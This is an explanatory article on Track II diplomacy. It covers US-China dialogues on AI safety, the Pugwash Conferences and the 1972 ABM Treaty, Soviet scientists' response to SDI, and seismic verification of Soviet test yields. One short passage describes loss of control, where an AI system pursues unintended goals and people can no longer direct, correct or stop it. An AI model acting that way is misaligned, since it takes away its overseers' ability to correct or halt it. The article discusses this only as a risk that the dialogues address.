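# Track II Diplomacy and Scientist-to-Scientist Dialogues on AI Safety

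## What unofficial diplomacy is and why AI scientists have taken it up

Track II diplomacy is unofficial contact between scientists, former officials and other private citizens from states that distrust each other. The participants discuss a problem that worries both sides, look for ways to handle it, and then try to interest their governments in what they find. American and Soviet scientists met this way during the Cold War to talk about nuclear weapons. American and Chinese experts began a similar dialogue on artificial intelligence and national security around 2019, and since 2023 Chinese and Western AI scientists have met in a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS).

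### The three tracks

The practice is much older than its name. In 1798 an American Quaker, Dr. Logan, went to Paris for private talks with French officials while the United States and France drifted towards war. Congress responded with the Logan Act, which was meant to stop private citizens from negotiating with foreign nations (Carson, 2012, *Track Two Diplomacy Transfer in the Middle East Peace Process*). The name came from *Foreign Policy According to Freud* (Davidson and Montville, 1981), a magazine article largely about the psychology of violent conflict. The article assumed that adversaries can respond to goodwill and reasonableness. By 1987 Joseph Montville, a US diplomat, had defined Track II in more practical terms. His definition, which he quotes again in the later essay *Track Two Diplomacy*, says that Track II helps official leaders by exploring possible solutions out of public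 view and is "in no way a substitute" for relations between governments.

Track I means official diplomacy, and Track II means talks among people who hold no government post. In Track 1.5, serving officials take part in an unofficial capacity alongside outside experts, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP).

Official and unofficial US–China talks on AI took place at about the same time in May 2024. Government envoys met in Geneva for their first official bilateral dialogue on AI (Track I), while American and Chinese specialists met in Thailand outside official channels, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). Official teams discussed AI again in September 2026, during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

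A Track 1.5 meeting can include officials in only one of its delegations. The Chinese Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American non-profit, held a Track 1.5 meeting of about 40 people in Beijing on 25 August 2026. The agenda included cooperation on AI, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). Feng (2026), in *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing*, lists officials from Chinese ministries and local governments among the participants, but on the American side only people from "strategic and business circles".

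People use these terms loosely. Montville counts the Oslo talks between Israelis and Palestinians as Track II that turned into Track I, while Carson calls them the best-known case of Track 1.5. Whether serving officials take part is still the most useful distinction, because it determines how freely people can speak and how much a foreign listener may infer from what they say.

### Purposes and participants

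Hussein Agha, Shai Feldman, Ahmad Khalidi and Ze'ev Schiff, two Palestinian and two Israeli analysts with long experience of unofficial talks, divided them by purpose into soft and hard. Soft talks help participants get to know each other and their views, while hard talks help to start negotiations on a political agreement, according to *Track-II Diplomacy* (2004), a Middle East Quarterly review of their book. Oslo is the standard example of hard talks. A Norwegian scholar began the contacts privately, officials took them over, and the process ended in the 1993 accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization.

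Kaye (2005), in *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy*, thought that Oslo had given people the wrong expectations. Many of the Middle Eastern and South Asian dialogues Kaye studied were "soft", meaning they tried only to lower tension or define a shared problem. Kaye also doubted that such talks work by making enemies like each other. France began to cooperate with Germany after 1945 because it saw an interest in doing so, and warmer feelings came decades later. Contact can even backfire. One Israeli participant left a meeting with a Syrian newly convinced that nobody could bridge the gap.

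The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing run the dialogue that began in about 2019. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part on the American side, similarly says in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that it is based on mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

Who attends a dialogue matters as much as its purpose. Retired officials know how a ministry reaches decisions and can get a hearing there, while scientists can judge whether a proposed measure would work. Of the two best-known Cold War series, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs were above all meetings of scientists, while the Dartmouth Conference for more than 30 years gathered what the Rockefeller Brothers Fund called "respected and well-connected private citizens". For AI, *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) concentrates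 on meetings of mostly technical people and advises organisers to have them investigate questions together instead of bargaining. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue relies more on former officials.

### How an idea reaches a government

Practitioners use "transfer" to mean the movement of an idea, contact or finding from unofficial talks into government decisions. John Burton, who ran early workshops in the 1960s, expected transfer to happen by itself because his participants were close to decision makers and the solutions would look obvious. Carson writes that practitioners took about a decade to see that they had to plan for it. The US–China nuclear talks in Shanghai in March 2024, which Reuters described in Dawn's *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan* (2024), are a small-scale example of the whole process.

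Organisers first look for participants whom officials trust but who no longer have to defend a ministry's position. Agha and his co-authors considered the participants' relationship with national leaders the "most crucial and decisive element". The United States sent about half a dozen former officials and scholars to Shanghai, and China sent scholars and analysts, including several former officers of the People's Liberation Army. In Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015), Peter Jones, a University of Ottawa scholar of unofficial talks, describes why it is hard to find people who are both trusted and independent. Well-connected people can carry a result to officials but tend to think as officials do, while independent people think more freely but are unknown in government. Practitioners call this the Autonomy Dilemma, and the only remedy Jones offers is vigilance.

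Participants next explore the dispute in private, usually in a small group that meets repeatedly, often with a neutral facilitator. They try to set aside official positions and examine what underlies the dispute. In Shanghai, the Americans asked whether China might use nuclear weapons if it were losing a war over Taiwan. The Chinese delegates replied that they were sure China would win without them, and that its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first still stood. The reply was useful, but much of it repeated Beijing's public line, and Jones warns organisers against letting talks become an exchange of official positions.

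The talks should produce something lasting, such as a paper, a joint statement, a glossary of terms or a telephone number that someone will answer in a crisis. The Shanghai meeting produced a report for the US government, which the organisers did not intend to publish.

Participants get such a product to officials by briefing them in confidence, sending memos, or writing opinion pieces. Sometimes participants later take office and bring it with them. Jones writes that several people who negotiated the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had earlier taken part in unofficial talks on the same subject. Participants who come home with changed views can meet resistance because their colleagues have not been through the same conversations.

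Last, officials adopt the idea or, more often, ignore it. Kaye found that few regional dialogues shifted official policy. Jones thinks unofficial talks probably did not cause the Iran agreement; he claims only that they made the negotiators familiar with each other and with each other's concerns. An earlier round of US–Iranian contacts, between 1997 and 2005, had little effect on policy because relations between the two countries were too volatile, according to USIP's *Track II Diplomacy*. After Shanghai, the State Department said that such talks could be "beneficial" but could not replace official ones, and by June 2024 China had not agreed to further formal negotiations. Timing explains some of these outcomes. Officials are most receptive to ideas when they are already looking for a new approach, though Jones argues that unofficial talks can help create such moments. Researchers measuring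 the effect of Track II have to separate it from these other influences.

### Why governments value deniability

A government can let private citizens try out an idea, see how the other side reacts, and then disown the conversation. Edelman says officials have "total deniability" and may take up part of what a dialogue produces or walk away. The dialogues also save time for serving officials, who he says cannot spend a hundred hours discussing every question or write a fifty-page study on each.

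The protection matters most where a government has publicly ruled out talking. Influential Israelis and Palestinians first made contact in unofficial settings, while Israeli law forbade citizens to meet anyone affiliated with the Palestine Liberation Organization. People close to South Africa's apartheid government also first met members of the banned African National Congress unofficially. John Major told the House of Commons that talking to the Provisional IRA would turn his stomach, although his government had already opened secret discussions through intermediaries.

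But deniability makes proposals harder to judge, because if a government can disown everything its citizens say, the other side cannot tell whether an attractive proposal has any backing. George Shultz, US Secretary of State in the 1980s, was "somewhat leery" of Track II for this reason, and more than once had his officials tell a foreign government that Washington had nothing to do with a private initiative. Ruhl, in Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy*, adds that states can use the meetings to gather intelligence or to plant exaggerated claims about their own capabilities. Ruhl's suggested remedies include keeping governments informed and asking for evidence.

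### Experts who share a diagnosis

None of this yet explains why an official should listen to scientists in particular. Political scientists have an answer in the *epistemic community*, a network of experts who share knowledge and causal beliefs and advise governments on that basis. Haas (1992), in *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, requires the members to have four things in common:

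- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem and which policies would change it
- standards for deciding what counts as valid knowledge in their field
- a common policy enterprise, meaning practices directed at the same set of problems

The mechanism begins when leaders face a problem whose consequences they can only partly estimate and whose outcome depends on what other states do. In Haas's account, they need an explanation of how some physical or social process works more than they need a guess about a rival's intentions. Experts supply that explanation, which influences what leaders take their country's interests to be. If experts in several countries give the same explanation, policies may converge.

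Adler (1992) applied the idea to nuclear arms control in *The emergence of cooperation*. A community of American experts worked out a theory of how two hostile powers could limit their arsenals, the US government adopted it as the basis for negotiation, and the ideas spread to the Soviet Union and into the 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missile systems. In Adler's account, the community was a coalition of factions that agreed on some things and fought over others. AI researchers, who disagree a good deal about how dangerous their systems are, would likewise not have to settle everything before having an effect.

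Haas concedes that the distribution of power between states still limits what experts can achieve. He cites research on postwar economic planning, where experts could agree only in areas removed from "the political whirl", a description that hardly fits AI. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, objects that most later research focused narrowly on groups of scientists and on single cases, which makes it hard to say how often such communities form and fail.

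### What the AI dialogues are about

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. By May 2026, such models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had found software security flaws that experts had missed for decades (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

That ability leads directly to misuse by non-state actors, one of the dangers the dialogues discuss. Criminals or terrorists could use a model to attack banks and infrastructure or help make a biological weapon. Edelman reports that Chinese participants raise the biological danger too.

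A different worry is loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The usual cause described in the literature is misalignment, where a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. This can happen without a malicious user. Guest and colleagues wanted their dialogues to focus on catastrophic risks of this kind.

The Brookings–Tsinghua group is mainly concerned with military accidents. Its members fear that AI could draw the United States and China into a war that neither had chosen. Guest and colleagues advised scientists to avoid military uses in their meetings, because people tend to see national security as zero-sum. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes limiting official talks to cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures.

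The United States and China are the main parties because they lead in building these systems and have poor relations. Guest and colleagues give both reasons, arguing that a dialogue adds most where relations are strained, since states on good terms would share safety information anyway. Distance gives little protection, because people can misuse a model far from the country where it was built.

The nuclear precedent fits AI poorly in one respect. Governments built and owned nuclear weapons, so when they promised limits, they were limiting their own property. Edelman calls AI "a private sector invention with a lot of help from academia", and no state has a monopoly on it. The difference is smaller in China, where Guest and colleagues pointed in 2023 to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a quasi-governmental developer with state funding. But American and Chinese officials both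 depend on outsiders for much of what they know about AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) lists nine American bodies that have some role in governing frontier AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for evaluating models or for diplomacy. Scientists who agree on how to test a dangerous model therefore have to persuade the companies that train such models as well as the two governments.

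## How Soviet and American scientists carried arms control ideas to their governments

Adler traced the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences to a community of American experts. If that is right, their ideas must have reached Moscow, and the best-documented route was through the Pugwash Conferences and a small study group that grew out of them. Historians can now follow parts of that route in minutes, private notes and Soviet party files. These records give much clearer evidence that ideas arrived than that a government acted on them.

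### How Pugwash worked

Soviet and Western scientists had hardly any contact while Stalin lived. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who later led Pugwash, recalls in Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash* that planning for a joint conference began soon after Stalin's death in 1953. The philosopher Bertrand Russell launched the project publicly in 1955 with a manifesto, also signed by Albert Einstein, that called on scientists to "assemble in conference" and discuss how to avert nuclear war. Twenty-two scientists met in July 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, at the home of the industrialist Cyrus Eaton, who paid for the meeting.

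Eaton's friendliness towards the Soviet Union soon embarrassed the American organisers. In September 1960 newspapers quoted him as saying the next conference would take place in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. According to the Pugwash historian Sachse, the three Americans on the Pugwash organising committee reacted more strongly than anyone in Washington.

Each country had its own Pugwash group, and a Continuing Committee based in London linked them. Participants came as individuals, at least in principle, and most meetings were small. The 1963 conference in Yugoslavia had 64 participants from 24 countries, including 13 Americans and 11 Soviets (Pugwash, 1963). One of its five working groups dealt with nuclear tests and how to detect them.

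A committee of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private learned society, planned American participation in the Pugwash conferences. In *Nineteenth Conference, Sochi, USSR*, Feld (1969) sent its members an agenda that the international organisers had settled in Moscow the week before. On the Soviet side, the Academy of Sciences proposed a delegation and the Communist Party decided whether it could go. *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) cites party files on one such decision. In January 1960 Rotblat suggested a Pugwash meeting in Geneva to help settle technical disagreements in the official talks on a nuclear test ban. Three weeks later the president of the Soviet academy asked the party's Central Committee for permission to send delegates, and its Secretariat took up the request in February.

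Much of the useful talk took place outside the formal sessions. *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs* (Brennan, 1963) describes a lunch in Cambridge, England, in 1962. General Talensky, a Soviet military writer, said that a friend who commanded a division had orders not to use his nuclear weapons without permission. Talensky thought his friend might use them anyway if the enemy was about to destroy his troops. Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, asked what would happen if the weapons had combination locks and only a higher headquarters knew the combinations. Talensky and two other Soviet delegates showed no interest. Lev Artsimovich, who headed the Soviet fusion programme, studied Brennan's sketch for half a minute and objected that the headquarters would become an attractive target. Brennan suggested well-protected reserve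 headquarters and gave the sketch to Artsimovich, who put it in his pocket.

Brennan felt sure that Artsimovich would take the idea home, but did not know whether the Soviet Union already had such locks or whether Artsimovich was still close enough to the weapons programme to do anything about them. Most records of these meetings also do not show what the scientists did with an idea afterwards.

Participants on both sides expected to report to officials. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) quotes the Soviet group's leader, Mikhail Millionshchikov, who wrote in 1972 that its members could "unofficially inform those government bodies" that dealt with disarmament. Several of the Americans had advised presidents. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* lists Franklin Long, who was then on the President's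 Science Advisory Committee, and Jerome Wiesner, who had been John F. Kennedy's science adviser.

### Sealed seismic stations

An underground nuclear test shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, so in the early 1960s the United States would not accept a ban on such tests unless inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor. Soviet officials objected that the inspectors would spy. Brennan heard the same objection at Pugwash and took it to mean that inspectors might locate Soviet missiles for the United States to target.

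A sealed, unmanned seismic station on Soviet soil offered a way round this. It would be close enough to pick up weak signals and would record them without a foreign crew. International staff would need to visit only the station. Accounts of Pugwash usually trace the idea to its London conference of September 1962, where Soviet and American scientists proposed it together. By 19 December, the Soviet government had offered to accept three of these "black boxes", and a British minister was answering a question about them in Parliament (Hansard, 1962).

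The short interval suggests that somebody carried the idea from London to Moscow. The Soviet delegation at Cambridge a few days before the London meeting included a seismologist, Riznichenko, who could have explained it to officials. Brennan's notes do not mention the boxes, but he recorded only his own private conversations, so the omission proves little. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, also had his own reasons to make the offer, since a sealed instrument allowed him to concede some verification while limiting the number of foreign inspectors.

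The offer did not produce agreement. The British minister said the stations could help to detect tests and, if well placed, to identify some of them, but could not replace inspection because they could not identify every event. In January 1963 the Soviet Union agreed to three inspections a year. The United States had wanted 10 to 12 and came down to seven, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, and the talks stalled there. In its official history of the Johnson years, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency says a comprehensive treaty was impossible in 1963 because of the dispute over verifying an underground ban. The treaty the two governments signed with Britain that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where stations on Soviet soil were not needed. In 1986, private American scientists set up seismic stations near a Soviet test site.

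Within about three months, the scientists had helped make a device part of the negotiations, but it could not settle the dispute over how many foreigners each side would let in.

Participants later disagreed about how much Pugwash had achieved in these years. Pugwash (1964) had "little doubt" that its discussions had inspired a 1962 Soviet proposal to keep a small nuclear force during disarmament. In his 1972 report, Millionshchikov credited Pugwash with proposals behind six treaties, including the test ban. But Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, point out that he wrote the report to persuade his government to keep supporting his group. Another Soviet participant, Vinogradov, complained at a closed meeting in 1967 that governments had not carried out a single Pugwash proposal.

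### The case against missile defence

The second idea, that a country could make itself less safe by defending its cities, ran against common sense. It took longer than the first idea but got further.

The argument for limiting anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming warheads, starts from deterrence. Each side refrains from attacking because the other could retaliate with its surviving missiles. If one side builds ABMs, the other worries that its surviving missiles will not get through, so it builds more missiles or puts several warheads on each. To the first side, those extra warheads look like preparation for a surprise attack, so it builds more as well. The defence would probably fail anyway, since decoys and additional missiles could overwhelm it. A treaty that kept defences very small would remove one motive for the arms race.

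Jack Ruina, an engineer who had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, made this case with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann in a paper for the Pugwash conference at Udaipur, India, in January 1964. The Soviet participants opposed it. Millionshchikov admitted nearly four years later that they had not thought it necessary to analyse the proposal. They assumed that nobody could restrict defensive weapons while leaving offensive ones alone, and they could not have explained a ban on defence to a Soviet public that remembered the Second World War.

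The Americans then continued the argument in a smaller group. Plans for a joint study group dated from a 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow. Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, took over the American side in 1963 with Ford Foundation money, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control (CISAC)*. Millionshchikov secured the Soviet academy's cooperation. The Soviet–American Disarmament Study Group first met off the record in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1964.

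In *Arms Control Physics* (1989), the physicist von Hippel credits two Soviet participants, Artsimovich and Millionshchikov, with helping to persuade their government after the 1964 discussions. If so, they had not yet succeeded by June 1967, when President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, and pressed him to limit missile defences. Kosygin refused, arguing that defences saved lives and that the two countries should restrict offensive weapons instead. The scientists had had little chance to change his mind, since by Doty's account the two groups had kept only loose contact over the previous three years.

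The study group met again in Moscow from 28 to 30 December 1967, six months after Glassboro. The minutes, in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, are the best evidence of what the Soviet scientists then thought. Their agenda already included keeping ABM systems "thin", a subject they had refused to analyse in 1964, but none of them fully accepted the American argument. Academician Aleksandr Shchukin, an engineer, repeated that defence was perfectly moral. He also pointed out that the "thin" defence the Americans proposed would be a cobweb and stop nothing if it was too weak to disturb the balance.

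Shchukin, on the Soviet side, asked whether the Americans were saying that Soviet defences had led them to put several warheads on one missile. George Rathjens, one of the Americans, said yes and named the new Poseidon missile as an example. He added that the United States was perhaps overreacting, but that it was happening. Soviet planners could use this information about American motives, which came from people who knew the programme well.

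The Americans were arguing for a policy that their government had just rejected. Ruina and Wiesner had advised it against missile defence, but it had decided to build a small system, officially to defend against China. Ruina told the Soviets that their ABM work had made it hard for American opponents of missile defence to win the argument.

Doty asked directly whether the Soviet Union would stop expanding its forces if the United States stayed at about 2,200 missiles and bombers. Millionshchikov replied that reductions were mainly a matter of confidence, then turned to Vietnam, which had already taken up most of the second day. He also said it was too early to put the group's questions to his government, because if he recommended them to a leader, the leader would examine him like a student and he would not know the answers. Artsimovich, the other man von Hippel credits, said only that the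 Soviets did not distinguish between thin and thick defences. The participants ended by drawing up a list of questions to study, including how to limit ABMs and how to count them against offensive missiles.

Several members of the Soviet group remarked with approval that the visiting Americans were now willing to limit offensive and defensive weapons together, which they had not been in 1964. The 1972 agreements limited both. The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defensive sites with at most 100 interceptors at each, and a separate Interim Agreement froze the number of offensive missile launchers. This evidence suggests that the Americans supplied the reasoning against missile defence, and that the Soviets held out until limits on offence were included.

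Some participants carried the discussion into official talks themselves. Henry Kissinger, who had spoken mostly about Vietnam in Moscow, became national security adviser in January 1969. Shchukin joined the Soviet delegation when negotiations opened later that year. We can't tell from either appointment which arguments persuaded the Politburo, and historians have few papers that would show it. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, note that many of the relevant records are still classified. They say Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion in which governments made policy and may also have influenced policy directly.

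Soviet leaders also had good reasons to sign that did not come from scientific meetings. Their missile defence system around Moscow did not work well. In May 1966 Spurgeon Keeny of the US National Security Council staff wrote that a very small number of missiles with decoys could probably overwhelm it, according to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017). It later emerged that the system's designers had planned for only six or seven incoming missiles. Soviet engineers could have discovered the system's weakness on their own, and could also have read the case against missile defence that the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin published in *Scientific American* in 1968.

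Evangelista lists other causes of cooperation, including the cost of the arms race and the rough equality the two arsenals eventually reached. Equality fits the timing well. In 1967 the Soviet Union was still catching up, so a freeze would have left it behind, but by 1972 this was no longer true.

In a comment on *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, its author argues that if the talks had any effect, they were necessary for Soviet negotiators to propose extensive limits on ABMs and to want a broad agreement. The author thinks they were probably not necessary for the treaty itself, because ordinary bargaining might have produced the same result. The minutes fit this view. They show Soviet scientists, one of them a future negotiator, learning and testing the American argument, but they do not show anyone in the Kremlin adopting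 it.

### The Soviet response to Star Wars

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan revived American missile defence by announcing what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop a shield against nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. Newspapers called it Star Wars. The Soviet leadership condemned it at once.

By then scientists from the two countries had a standing channel. The US National Academy of Sciences' Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) had been meeting a Soviet counterpart since June 1981, according to von Hippel. It shares its initials with the American Academy's older committee. In the spring of 1983 Soviet scientists founded a public body, the Committee of Soviet Scientists Against the Nuclear Threat. Its leading members were the physicist Evgenii Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, the head of the Soviet space research institute.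 Velikhov held talks with Garwin, by then a veteran critic of missile defence. Later that year a delegation from the Federation of American Scientists, a group that campaigned for arms control, went to Moscow to discuss SDI.

Sagdeev's institute published a report on space-based defences in 1984, and a revised version appeared in several languages two years later. Velikhov and Sagdeev advised against copying the American programme because the Soviet Union could defeat a shield more cheaply than it could build one. They made this argument publicly at a Moscow press conference in December 1985, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to 'Star Wars'*. The proposed countermeasures included space mines, coatings to protect missiles from lasers, and more missiles. Velikhov said the Soviet Union would not join in "any adventures" of the American kind.

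A deputy chief of the general staff sat beside the scientists, which makes it hard to measure their influence. Generals and missile designers had their own reasons to prefer countermeasures, which meant orders for new weapons. Podvig (2013) writes that the Soviet Union started several projects in the mid-1980s to build missiles that could get past an SDI-like system. Georgii Arbatov, a foreign policy adviser who had attended the 1967 meeting, later complained that Moscow's propaganda against SDI had encouraged costly and unnecessary responses, and Sagdeev held similar views. The scientists' advice may have helped prevent a Soviet version of SDI, but it did not limit spending on missiles.

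American scientists probably had more effect on whether the Soviet Union held up disarmament until Reagan gave in on SDI. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985, at first refused large cuts in offensive weapons unless the United States restricted SDI. In April Jeremy Stone, head of the Federation of American Scientists, argued against this condition to a Moscow audience. He said that SDI would lose political support in the United States if both sides began to cut their offensive weapons, but would gain support if no cuts were in prospect.

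Gorbachev dropped the condition for intermediate-range missiles in 1987, and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, dropped it for long-range ones in 1989. The evidence for a link to the scientists is better here than in the ABM case. Sergei Akhromeev, who was chief of the general staff, claimed in his memoirs that Shevardnadze was ready to make the second concession by December 1987, while Akhromeev himself and the diplomat Georgii Kornienko insisted that the Americans give up missile defence first. Sagdeev told Evangelista in an interview that by 1989 he was an informal adviser reporting directly to Shevardnadze. But the idea could also have come from Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and former dissident, who was urging the same course in Moscow by 1987.

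Podvig (2017), in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, concluded from official Soviet documents that SDI was not decisive in advancing arms control and seriously complicated the negotiations. This contradicts a popular rival explanation, that SDI pushed the Soviet Union into agreements by posing a technological challenge it could not meet. Much of the new material came from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the party secretary in charge of the defence industry. The findings weaken the case that American pressure led to the agreements, but they don't prove that the scientists were responsible, because Podvig also finds that Soviet positions came out of bargaining among the military, the defence industry and the political leadership.

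### Why a closed state could act quickly

A single party controlled travel, publishing and military information in the Soviet Union. Evangelista argues that this centralisation made it very hard for outsiders and their Soviet allies to reach a leader, but allowed a leader who liked their idea to order the whole state to carry it out. In *Unarmed Forces*, he adds that foreign scientists mattered partly because they brought information into a closed society, and concludes that at times they played a crucial role in moderating Soviet policy.

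In the United States almost anyone could make a proposal, but they then had to defend it against Congress, the armed services and rival experts. Wiesner and Ruina lost the argument over missile defence in 1967 even though they had spent years close to the White House.

The strongest support for this theory is that Soviet arms control supporters had less success in getting their policies carried out after the Communist Party lost its monopoly on power in about 1989, even though they could then campaign freely. Officers who wanted to continue nuclear tests and engineers who designed missile defences could now campaign too. In the early 1990s, American test-ban campaigners gained influence in Washington while their Russian colleagues were losing it in Moscow. In *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (Spencer, 1994), Evangelista says the change happened because Gorbachev had lost control and other pressures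 were acting on policy.

Evangelista also considers whether Soviet leaders had their own reasons for opening their country to inspection. Paul Nitze, a veteran American negotiator, believed they expected to learn more from inspections than the Americans would. Evangelista answers that the boldest Soviet steps gave Moscow nothing to inspect in return. In 1987, for example, the Soviets let an American delegation examine a disputed radar near Krasnoyarsk. The delegation's experts rejected the Pentagon's claim that the radar could direct a missile defence, and also disbelieved the Soviet claim that it tracked objects in space. They thought it best suited to early warning of an attack.

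Podvig's documents suggest that the theory overstates how much a leader's approval could settle, if generals and weapons makers bargained over policy even before 1989. The new missile projects of the 1980s went ahead while Velikhov and Sagdeev had access to the top leaders.

### Delegates under instruction

Critics in the United States said from early on that the Soviet scientists were not free to speak for themselves. A Senate subcommittee on internal security published a staff analysis of Pugwash in 1961. The harshest critics called the conferences a Communist front, while others thought that Western scientists who favoured arms control were unknowingly serving Soviet foreign policy. Soviet hardliners suspected that Pugwash served Western imperialism.

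The critics were right that the party controlled the Soviet delegations. It approved them, and the delegates worked within limits that others could see. In 1961 and 1962, Brennan sat on a board that planned an international journal on arms control. The Soviet members seemed to want the journal, but at the London conference they told the board, with visible reluctance, that no Russian edition could circulate freely in the Soviet Union, at least at first. Brennan guessed that Soviet officials had realized they might have to print articles they could not veto.

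But a delegate whom the state trusted enough to send could get a hearing when he came back, which an independent critic without connections could not. That made such delegates more useful to anyone who wanted to put an idea before the Soviet government. Millionshchikov was a vice-president of the Soviet academy. Vasilii Emelyanov, another regular, had run the state committee on atomic energy until 1961, and Brennan understood that he had friends as highly placed as Khrushchev.

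The Americans were not wholly independent either. Some kept in close touch with the White House, partly because this made the Soviets take them more seriously. At the 1962 London conference, Brennan and a colleague handed out copies of an arms control speech by the deputy secretary of defence, which a Pentagon official had sent by air. In the early 1960s the State Department also forbade advisers to the government's arms control agency from pursuing separate contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

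Instructions made it harder to know what to believe. At Cambridge in 1962, Talensky announced that the Soviet Union had taken American theories about mobile missiles very seriously and now had plenty of such weapons. Brennan suspected that Talensky had made the claim so that Americans would report it, and that it might have little to do with the truth. But because Talensky neither read nor spoke English, Brennan inferred that somebody in Moscow must have been translating American strategic writing or discussing it with him.

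## How private American scientists monitored a Soviet nuclear test site

In July 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), and the Soviet Academy of Sciences began taking seismic measurements together around the main Soviet nuclear test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. They wanted to show that seismology could verify a complete ban on nuclear tests. Both sides could inspect the instruments and keep the records, whereas Americans at Pugwash could rarely check what a Soviet delegate told them. The work was also relevant to a dispute over whether the Soviet Union was breaking an existing limit on nuclear tests.

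### The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibited underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate had not approved the treaty, but both governments said they were keeping to it. Neither had inspectors at the other's test site, so each estimated the other's yields from seismic waves recorded outside the testing country.

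From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) blame these accusations on a faulty method of converting seismic signals to yield. They were not neutral, since Paine worked for the NRDC and van der Vink for a university consortium that was installing seismic stations in the Soviet Union, but other seismologists agreed with them on this point.

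The conversion has two steps. Seismologists first work out a magnitude, *m*, from the P waves, which are compression waves and usually arrive first. They take the logarithm of the wave's amplitude divided by its period, correct for distance, and average the results from many stations. They then find the yield, *Y*, in kilotons from the relation

*m* = *a* + *b* log *Y*

where *a* is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion and *b* sets how fast magnitude rises with yield.

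Both constants come from past explosions of known yield and depend on local geology. The upper mantle beneath Nevada, where the United States tested, is hot and weakens P waves. The mantle beneath Semipalatinsk absorbs less, so an explosion of the same size there sends a stronger signal to distant stations. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) quotes one pair of formulas for the two sites, and the National Academies' *Seismic Magnitudes and Source Strengths* gives another. The last column applies each formula to a test of magnitude 6.1.

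| Source of constants | Test site | *a* | *b* | Yield at magnitude 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khalturin and colleagues | Nevada | 3.92 | 0.81 | about 490 kilotons |
| Khalturin and colleagues | Semipalatinsk | 4.45 | 0.75 | about 160 kilotons |
| National Academies | Nevada | 3.87 | 0.86 | about 390 kilotons |
| National Academies | Semipalatinsk | 4.45 | 0.77 | about 140 kilotons |

In the first row, log *Y* = (6.1 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.69, so the yield is more than three times the 150-kiloton limit. In the second, log *Y* = (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.20, so the yield is close enough to the limit that measurement error could explain the difference. An analyst who applied a Nevada formula to this Soviet test would report a large violation when there was probably none.

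American officials had known about the problem since the 1960s. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons. In 1977 the scientific panel advising the Air Force's monitoring centre agreed that yield estimates for Soviet tests needed a correction, but it recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to make sure it didn't underestimate Soviet yields. The government kept its own constants secret, but the formulas above can illustrate the effect of half a correction. If an analyst closes only half the gap between the first two rows, a magnitude of 6.1 still gives about 280 kilotons.

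Even with the best available correction, yield estimates for a few Soviet tests exceeded 150 kilotons, but only by amounts that random error could explain. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) endorsed studies that found the Soviet tests consistent with the limit. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, traced the accusations to a failure to allow for geology.

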